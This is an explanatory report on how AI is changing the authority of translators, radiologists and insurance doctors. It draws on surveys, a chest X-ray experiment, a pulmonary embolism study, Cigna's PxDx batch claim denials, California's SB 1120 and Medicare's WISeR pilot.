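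The British translators also disliked post-editing, rating their enjoyment of it at 2.36 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Sakamoto and colleagues also found that those who did more of it gave lower ratings to seven aspects of their working lives. The strongest link was with "job fit", or how far the work uses a translator's skills and knowledge, followed by relations with agencies and clients, then control at work. Perceived fairness of pay had the weakest link. This is roughly what Hackman and Oldham's model of motivating work would predict, since post-editing reduces variety and autonomy.

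These are correlations, and bargaining power may explain part of them. Members who worked directly with more clients, rather than through agencies, felt more in control and more fairly paid, and were less willing to take on post-editing. Translators who depend on agencies may get more post-editing and also worse terms for everything else.

The members scored better than a comparison group of UK university staff on five of six aspects of working life, including stress and work-life balance. The exception was control at work, where they averaged 2.91 against the university staff's 3.45. Only just over a quarter of the members felt they earned a fair rate for their experience.

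*Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) analyses answers from 216 UK freelance translators in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Their median profit, adjusted to full-time hours, was £28,125. This was below the median UK salary of £29,500 for people without a degree, although 93% of the translators had one. About 82% said they had little or no power to negotiate higher rates, and 72% said working conditions had deteriorated.

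Even so, 69% found the work very or somewhat fulfilling. Penet and colleagues worry that this fulfilment has hidden how poor the conditions are, because people who love a job put up with more. Of the respondents, 48% would be unlikely to recommend translation as a career. Asked how the public sees translators, 40% said "unimportant", the most common answer, and fewer than 6% thought the public saw them as important. These answers reflect translators' own perceptions, and the public's view may differ.

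In Quebec, 44% of the translators surveyed were nonetheless ambivalent about AI in their profession, and more of the rest were positive than negative. Some 29% were thinking of leaving because of AI, 18% were undecided and 53% were not thinking of it. In the UK survey a year earlier, 66% intended to stay for at least five more years. The questions differed, so the two results don't show that translators are becoming more inclined to leave. Only 175 of the 499 people who started the long Quebec questionnaire finished it, and they may have been the ones who cared most about the subject.

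### Translators who keep control

The 50 American translators reported high control and autonomy over their translation technology, with moderate pressure to use particular tools. This needn't contradict the low British score for control, because the British questions covered the work environment in general. A freelancer may be free to switch off a program and still have no say over the deadline. The Americans expected to lose some of their control as AI spread, and they blamed AI companies, agencies and clients for this more than the software. For several of them, autonomy meant deciding when to use a tool, or having the last word on the finished text.

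Post-editing can leave room for judgement. Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026), in *You Sneak the Human Back in*, draw on 110 interviews with trained translators across Europe. In their account, automatic translation pushes the work towards speed and efficiency, but translators recover creative control by working closely with clients to fit a text to its readers, using software to develop their own ideas, sharing strategies with colleagues, and treating post-editing, "often dismissed as scum work", as a chance to interpret.

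These interviews are good evidence that translators can do more with a machine draft than fix its grammar, but weaker evidence of how many do. Translators paid a low rate per word lose money when they rework a draft carefully. The first of the four ways is also easier for translators who can talk to the client directly.

Handing over the expert part of the work to AI may be a loss for translators even when no agency insists on it. In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2025) studied translators who had taken up generative AI on their own initiative, mostly to be more productive. They interviewed 41 translators and analysed 268 survey responses, and concluded that relying on AI too heavily weakened professional identity, especially when translators used it for tasks that call for expertise. They set the threshold for statistical significance at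 p < 0.10 rather than the usual 0.05, so the individual effects are less certain.

### The certified translator's seal

Courts, registries and immigration offices in many countries accept some foreign documents only with a translation by a sworn or certified translator. A ceremonial role for translators is easiest to imagine in this work. A birth certificate is short and formulaic, so software may well translate it without a mistake, but the office will still require the translator's stamp.

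A translator who stamps or signs a translation is usually certifying that it is complete and faithful to the original. Translators can honestly certify a machine's draft if they have checked every name and date against the source, but not if they haven't read it. The stamped page may look the same in both cases, so whether the translator makes this check matters more than whether software is allowed. As drafts improve, a careful check finds fewer errors and becomes more tempting to skip, though personal liability for mistakes, where the law imposes it, gives translators a reason to keep checking.

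A reserved title may protect little of the wider translation market. In Quebec, "certified translator" is a reserved title, and 92% of the respondents to Bowker and Rodrigues's survey who described their background held it. Reports of lost work and of clients who insisted on AI tools were still common. Reserving the title restricts who may use it, but a company that wants its manuals in French may not need a certified translator. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, has announced that it will lay off 25% of its workforce by 2030.

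In Abbott's terms, certified translators have a strong legal claim to a small part of the work. They could keep that part long after losing much of the rest, although a living that depended on stamping translations would be precarious.

### Software or agencies?

A little arithmetic helps to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of pricing. In an invented example, a translator who translates 400 words an hour at 10p a word earns £40 an hour. Post-editing lets her finish 600 words an hour. If the agency pays 8p a word for this, she earns £48, and if it pays 5p, she earns £30. Her hourly pay stays the same when the discount is

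1 − (words per hour from the source ÷ words per hour post-editing)

which here is 1 − 400/600, or a third. The quality of the software largely determines how much faster she can work, but she and the agency have to bargain over the discount. The same program can make her richer or poorer.

Freelancers with little bargaining power tend to fare worse. Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article based on interviews with four Chinese translators, reports that since 2024 agencies have cut their rates by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time. Agencies now also deduct repeated words from the count, and many have switched to AI drafts with human checking, which pays less but still takes considerable work. The usual rate for written translation has fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200, and offers of 30 or 40 are common at the bottom of the market. Two of the four translators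 did better by finding their own clients. One earned up to 200 yuan, and the other accepted nothing below 250.

The British freelancers rarely blamed technology for their incomes. Of the 71 negative comments that Penet and colleagues counted on a question about satisfaction with income, 33 cited a shrinking market, 15 cited agencies' practices, and only five explicitly mentioned technology. But the market may be shrinking because clients use software, as one respondent believed, so the count probably understates technology's role. Respondents mentioned technology far more often when commenting on their future prospects.

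A fall in the translation industry's revenue or employment can't by itself measure the effect of AI. HitHorizons' *Europe's Language Services in Decline* reports that the revenue of European translation and interpreting companies fell by 11% between 2022 and 2024, and their number of employees by about 5%. The 30 largest companies lost 37% of their revenue while the others grew by 7%, so some of the work may have moved to smaller firms. In China the number of translators grew by 0.9% a year even as the industry's output fell in 2025, though the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. The pandemic and the withdrawal of foreign firms also hurt Chinese translators.

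The technology seems to be the main reason translators have lost the first draft and, with it, much of the use of their skill. In the UK, post-editing was linked most closely to job fit, and Mao and Zheng found a similar loss among people who had chosen the software themselves. Low hourly pay, short deadlines and compulsory post-editing come more from agencies' pricing and freelancers' weak position, as suggested by the fact that translators with direct clients fare better. The two causes also reinforce each other, because an agency that can get a passable draft for almost nothing has less reason to give way in a negotiation.

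Better contracts could improve the pay for post-editing, but they wouldn't bring back the easy texts on which beginners used to learn. The Chinese translators described a market in which clients want years of experience that newcomers can't get. Experienced translators may also be less willing to train newcomers. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, 27% were no longer willing to because of AI tools, and another 21% were less willing than before. In Quebec, a degree counts towards the certified title only if it includes such a placement.

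## Radiology: who decides what the scan shows

Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans and write reports for the doctors who ordered them. Those doctors want an accurate report and have little reason to care who produced it. Once software could recognise images, radiologists therefore seemed at least as much at risk of replacement as translators. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He said people should stop training new radiologists, and he compared those already working to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but hasn't looked down.

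Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Joshua Gans, another economist, who was at Hinton's talk, gives a lower 2025 figure of $520,000, still over 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that decade, so a good part of the increase was inflation. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

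Several of the reasons have little to do with how well software reads scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures, so they can spend the time that software saves on other work. Demand has also grown, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

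Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had been only about analysing images. That narrower forecast is harder to dismiss, because radiologists could keep their jobs and salaries and still sign the reports while software decided what the scans showed. Pay is a poor guide to professional authority, as it was for American doctors in the 1970s and 1980s.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how radiologists use an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and gave them past cases from Stanford's health system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results),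 both or neither. Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, so the researchers could compare the same person's readings across them.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each condition from the image alone. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to estimate the same probabilities. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average estimate was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with a panel of experts.

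The two broad findings in the main analysis were cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. An ideal combination of a radiologist's assessment and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions fell far short of this ideal and were on average no more accurate than without them. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the prediction made them more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI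 lacked.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model works with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner would give this evidence and their own opinion a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own opinion, with estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88.

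In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI offers separate evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. The radiologist should then raise the estimate to 50%, but with the estimated weights raises it only to about 30%.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight loses some of its benefit, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' readings worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Their readings got worse because they also treated the prediction as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

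Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, this is a reason to worry more. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a shadow that makes the condition look 60% likely. If the shadow were what it seemed, the AI would usually have detected it too and given a much higher figure, so 30% should be reassuring. But a radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence becomes more worried. The researchers estimate that the radiologists' way of weighing the evidence pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI made them less accurate.

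Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI. They used the diagnosis of cloudy areas as their example and valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Hospitals normally use such software to assist radiologists, but few cases should be handled that way.

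These radiologists' role was far from ceremonial, since they gave their own view more than three times the weight they gave the AI's. Many would have been more accurate if they had given their own view less weight. The proposed division of labour wouldn't make their role ceremonial either, because radiologists would decide the cases assigned to them and have no part in the others.

Hospitals today shouldn't rely on the exact shares. CheXpert is old, and a newer system that also used the clinical notes might take away the radiologists' main advantage. The participants had seen only 50 worked examples of the AI's output before they began, and people might get better at combining it with their own judgment with practice. Even without that practice, 48% of them did better on average when they used the AI.

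### Radiologists at work with a clot detector

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied how 389 radiologists worked in practice in an American hospital system that introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. The software checks each scan and, if it finds a suspected clot, moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

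When the AI found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time, and when it flagged one, they agreed 84% of the time. Across all scans, radiologists rejected a flag in 1.7% of cases and diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found in another 1.6%. They therefore overrode the AI in about 3.3% of scans, or one in thirty, which is several times the rate of either of the two hard-to-distinguish reviewers in the earlier example. By this measure the radiologists still had real authority, and each override could decide whether a patient received blood thinners.

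The radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right. They may also have slipped into automation bias, giving the software more weight than its accuracy warranted, or responded to pressure from employers and fear of lawsuits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't separate these explanations, since all of them predict the same fall. The underweighting in the chest X-ray experiment might be typical of people who are new to a system, and the hospital figures are consistent with that.

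Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of positive flags and male radiologists 18.0%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers also compared radiologists by experience, workload and use of the software, so one such result could easily be chance. The difference also doesn't show which group was right more often.

Individual radiologists seemed to differ even more. Some rejected half of their flags in a year, while the median radiologist's rejection rate fell to zero. But the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about one in nine, or roughly seven a year. With so few flags, a careful radiologist could easily go a year without rejecting one, so neither extreme is strong evidence about how carefully a radiologist works.

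The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who did so for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags. Agreement was about 81% among both those who hardly ever did so and those who did so most often. Some radiologists may disagree with the software because they ignore it and others because they check it closely, so the override rate alone can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

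Later scans offer a little evidence on whether the overrides were correct. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The table shows the second scan's result for cases where the radiologist and the AI had disagreed about the first.

| First scan | Second scan: both found no clot | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist found a clot |
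|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Patients in the top row had probably received treatment before their second scan, so a clot that the radiologist saw and the AI didn't may have dissolved by then. The row therefore doesn't show that radiologists were often wrong in these cases. In the bottom row, nearly a third of the rejected flags were followed by a scan on which the radiologist and the AI agreed there was a clot. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed afterwards. The percentages correspond to only about 48 patients in the top row and 26 in the bottom one, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random.

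The AI's effect on diagnosis is just as hard to detect. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before they had the software and 10.3% afterwards, and the death rate among patients hardly changed. Either the AI rarely changed the diagnosis, or the additional clots it helped find and the false alarms it prevented were about equal in number.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag leaves a record of it. If the patient turns out to have had the condition, a lawyer can tell the jury that the computer found it and the doctor dismissed it. Bernstein and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2025 experiment with 1,334 adults. About half judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed, and the rest judged one accused of missing lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared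 with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it.

The radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases, but fared better when the AI had missed it too. A rational radiologist who is nearly sure that a flag is false might therefore accept it anyway, or at least order another test. The patient may then get an unnecessary scan or blood thinners that cause bleeding. Patients can presumably sue over this as well, but the figures cover only missed findings. A real jury, unlike the people in the experiment, would also hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before deciding. Still, radiologists and hospital lawyers may respond to a risk like this long before any court has confirmed it.

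Radiologists can still overrule the AI, but they may have lost some epistemic authority, which is the standing to be believed about what a scan shows. Many people seem to have treated the AI's opinion as a reason to think that a competent doctor would have seen the bleed. The formal authority to overrule the AI is worth less when radiologists have to justify each use of it against a machine that the public trusts.

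A radiologist could reduce the risk by recording an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards, a procedure that Bernstein and colleagues examined in a 2026 study. The first opinion would be evidence that the radiologist had read the scan independently. It would also keep the radiologist from ending up like Aghion and Tirole's thesis jurors, who usually come in too late to object. The procedure takes extra time, though, and hospitals often buy the software hoping to save time.

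Reading the scan first doesn't guarantee a better final answer, because a radiologist can form an independent view and still combine it badly with the AI's. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, some radiologists gave an opinion on 50 patients without the AI and then looked at the same patients again with it. The estimates of underweighting and double counting come partly from this group.

### When the software writes the report first

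In the embolism study, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived. Newer products draft the report before the radiologist opens the scan, which puts the radiologist in much the same position as a translator who corrects machine translations.

One such product is Cognita CXR, which drafts findings for chest X-rays for a licensed radiologist to review and finalise. AuntMinnie reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the review of a device but doesn't approve it. In the company's own tests, radiologists who used it improved their detection of certain findings by 16% to 65% and worked 18% more efficiently. If the efficiency figure means 18% more reports in the same time, the time per report fell by only about 15%, far less than if the radiologists had merely signed the drafts.

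Aidoc is testing a system that drafts complete reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the company's study of more than 20,000 cases, in which specialists judged the finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. This is a sensible way to test whether patients get better reports, but researchers would also have to count how often radiologists change a draft in a way that affects treatment to learn whether the radiologist's role is becoming ceremonial.

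Drafting may make that number very small. Doctors are used to computer alerts that they can safely overrule, but Smithsonian Magazine describes a future in which radiologists check AI decisions that are nearly all correct and look for the rare exception. Paul Yi, a radiologist at a children's hospital in Memphis, says this will take "a whole mental rewiring". One former emergency radiologist used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If one draft in a hundred contained a serious error, a radiologist with that workload would have to find one or two a night, with no indication of which drafts contained them.

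### Readings without a radiologist

Regulators now allow some images to be reported without a human reading them. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it had obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist must still read each of the others. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, so a woman who goes to her doctor with a lump still gets a human reading.

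If the software cleared 60 of every 100 mammograms and two radiologists read each of the rest, radiologists would do 80 readings instead of 200. If only one read each, they would do 40.

The best-known evidence for Vara's software comes from a different use of it. MedTech Dive describes a study that the company funded and *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, covering more than 460,000 women in 2021–2023. It compared the usual two readings with two readings supported by AI, and radiologists with AI support found more cancers. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of women or their radiologists may explain part of the result. It still counts against any general claim that AI assistance doesn't help radiologists, which the chest X-ray experiment might seem to support. Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so the study doesn't show what happens when no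 radiologist reads them.

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and Vara meets this requirement by monitoring the system as a whole. Its software tracks changes in equipment, the share of women with a detected cancer and the share called back for more tests. If these figures go outside set limits, the clinic returns to full human reading. This monitoring may quickly reveal that the AI is misreading images from a new scanner. It is less suited to detecting a single missed cancer, which may be discovered only years later.

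This arrangement is similar to Freidson's idea that a profession can keep its authority as a body while most of its members lose theirs, but here a company designed the checks. Whether radiologists keep authority over screening may depend on who sets the limits.

Vara calls its certificate a world first, which is true for breast screening but not for all radiology. The Verge reported in 2022 on the company Oxipit's earlier European certificate for chest X-rays and on similar products elsewhere.

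| Place | Images | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Screening mammograms | Since 2026, Vara's software may report clearly normal ones alone |
| European Union | Chest X-rays | Since 2022, Oxipit's software may report normal ones alone |
| United Kingdom | Chest X-rays | A product received clearance in 2020 to identify normal ones, but in 2022 a radiologist still had to evaluate every decision |
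| United States | Photographs of the eye | Since 2018, software may detect diabetic eye disease alone (this is ophthalmology, not radiology) |
| United States | Scans under Medicare and Medicaid | A licensed physician must do the final reading for the programme to pay |

A certificate lets a company sell the software for this use, but a screening programme still has to decide to use it. Vara itself expects adoption to be gradual, because the people who write national guidelines have had no product of this kind to consider until now. All three radiology products in the table also deal with normal images, and none is authorised to diagnose a disease and send the patient for treatment without a doctor.

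### The dispute over replacing radiologists

Some hospital managers would like to go further. Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, told a panel on 25 March 2026 that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. He suggested letting AI read breast-screening images first and having radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He expected "major savings". Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said this would be "a game-changer".

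David Lubarsky, who heads another hospital network in New York State, told the panel that the AI his hospitals use is better than people. For women who aren't at high risk, he said, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few women who go for screening have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 did, a program that declared everyone healthy would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000, and three misses would be about 6% of the cancers. That may still be better than radiologists do, but the comparison requires their miss rate on the same women.

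Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that Katz's remarks proved that "confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients". He predicted that any attempt at AI-only readings would immediately lead to harm and death. He also said hospitals are happy to cut costs even if it harms patients, as long as it is legal.

Both men have an interest in the answer, since radiologists are a large expense for Katz and AI-only readings would take work from Suhail's profession. Less than six months later, European regulators certified something close to Katz's specific proposal, so it is hard to call the proposal naive. But his broader claim doesn't follow from it. Reading screening mammograms is an unusually uniform task, and nearly all of them are normal. A hospital that automated it would still need radiologists for emergency scans, cancer patients and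 abnormal mammograms. Suhail's warning about patient harm may well be right for many of those scans.

Katz asked his fellow chief executives why they shouldn't press New York State to let AI read images without a radiologist. Changing state rules wouldn't be enough, because Medicare and Medicaid would still refuse to pay for those readings. This payment rule protects radiologists' jobs, but it could also make their role ceremonial. Even if radiologists hardly ever improved on the software's reading, hospitals would have to keep paying them to do a final one. Under Katz's plan, radiologists would no longer read normal mammograms but would still make real decisions about the rest.

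Losing the normal scans also has drawbacks. Trainees presumably learn what a healthy breast or lung looks like by reading many of them, much as beginners in translation learned on easy texts. Experienced radiologists who saw only suspicious images might also find it harder to recognise a normal one. Researchers have already looked for this kind of skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

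## Doctors who sign decisions made by software

In many American states, a health insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until a doctor has reviewed it. Like Medicare's requirement that a physician do the final reading of a scan, this rule guarantees that a doctor takes part, but not that the doctor's judgement affects the decision. The rule also gives insurers a reason to look for the cheapest review the law allows.

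### How Cigna refused claims in batches

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled claims for some cheap tests and treatments. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill against a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers each procedure medically necessary. If the codes match, the software approves the claim. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, and the patient gets a refusal letter with that doctor's signature.

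Former Cigna employees said that the company's medical directors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read five words in 1.2 seconds. Reading a one-page file of 500 words takes two minutes, not counting any time to think about it.

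| Time per claim | Claims in an eight-hour day | Hours needed for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 10,000 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 50,000 |

One director refused 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. At the average speed, that would take an hour a day. No director seems to have signed 24,000 refusals a day. Reading a one-page file for each of the 300,000 claims would have kept about 31 doctors busy full time.

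Cigna had a financial reason to avoid full reviews. Former executives said that the normal process for refusing a claim, in which a nurse screened it and a medical director then reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often paid small claims instead. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review would have cost more than that, so the plan saved money only if the doctor did very little. A brief look might still have been affordable. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes costs $5, plus the cost of getting the file.

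Until then Cigna had paid for the nerve test without anyone reviewing the claims, so for this test, at least, the software didn't take a decision away from a doctor. It made refusals cheap enough to be worthwhile, and the law required a doctor to sign them. The medical directors' role in PxDx may therefore have been ceremonial from the start.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, not AI or an algorithm. It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It also said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that the savings go to employers and other clients. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the software approved about 4.7 million claims in the same two months.

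Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. But Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He thought the list simply let Cigna identify claims it was entitled to refuse, and that manual reviews would add to the cost of medicine.

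Muney's defence is the more interesting one because medical judgement may have gone into the list even if the doctors who signed the decisions used none. Muney was a doctor himself, and Cigna says its coverage policies rest on published research. His defence is close to Freidson's view that a profession can keep its authority while its ordinary members follow rules. If the list is right, a doctor who reads every file will mostly reach the same decisions as the software.

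The list won't be right for every patient, though. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably couldn't have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside the company found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records, so an independent review may have helped van Terheyden more than a longer one would have. Few patients get that far, since Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

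### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it didn't fit what the plans actually said. It added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't be overseeing the algorithm. At this stage a court must assume the patients' allegations are true, so it made no finding about how long the doctors actually spent.

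The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. As Cigna describes the ruling, they couldn't point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover their tests. They may therefore have had a right to a doctor's decision even if they had no right to the money. The court treated the doctor's formal authority as something Cigna owed its members, whether or not it would have changed the result.

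Patients can find it hard to tell who or what refused their claim. Three of the original six plaintiffs couldn't pursue their complaints about PxDx, because Cigna gave evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims and they had no evidence that it had. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

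According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, and Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one more patient from the case in August 2026, leaving two. Before the trial, the court must decide whether these two can represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way. The parties proposed to file their arguments on this question by March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

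### What California now requires of the doctor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Its sponsor, state senator Josh Becker, told the Mountain View Voice that AI "should never replace the expertise and judgment of physicians". The act bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. State law already allowed only such professionals to deny care, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule.

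The act requires the professional to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A medical director who sees only two codes would struggle to meet this standard. The software must also use such information and can't rely solely on data about groups of patients.

However, the act sets only maximum times for the review, generally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, so it does not directly penalise an insurer for a review that is too quick. It also does not require the insurer to record how much of the file the doctor read, or to publish how often doctors disagree with the software. Regulators may inspect the software, but they would need that information to tell whether the doctors were doing more than signing.

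Another requirement may do more to slow down the doctors who sign refusals. A written refusal to a treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If a director signed 3,000 refusals a day and 1% of the treating doctors called to object, he would get 30 calls a day about patients whose files he might never have opened.

Other states had relevant laws before AI became the main worry. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate claims under employers' group plans. Its regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply.

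### Medicare's trial of AI

Cigna's system was used to decide who paid for a test after the patient had had it. Prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer's permission before treating the patient, can delay or prevent treatment. Traditional Medicare, which mainly covers older Americans, rarely required it until January 2026, when the government began a trial called WISeR in six states. Under the trial, private companies use AI to evaluate requests for 13 services, and a human clinician must review every refusal.

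This is much the same safeguard as in private insurance, but early figures from Texas suggest that the doctors had real authority. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If so, the physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Radiologists in the embolism study rejected only about 12% of the AI's positive flags by their second year. The Texas figures cover a short period, and some requests may have succeeded because the treating doctor supplied a missing document. They still show that a mandatory doctor's review isn't inevitably ceremonial.

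The companies have a financial interest in refusing requests, because their pay depends on how much spending they prevent. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) notes that they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved.

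Some of the trouble came from delays and unready software, and had little to do with how carefully anyone reviewed a refusal. Medicare's target for an answer is 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days, according to the EFF records. Another company, Innovaccer, warned that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request until the software was. Doctors complained that patients were crying in pain while they waited.

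Federal officials say that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found that use of the services in Medicare's pilot fell immediately, but their study can't determine whether patients needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Some doctors may have stopped requesting authorisation, and a clinician who reviews refusals never sees those patients' cases.

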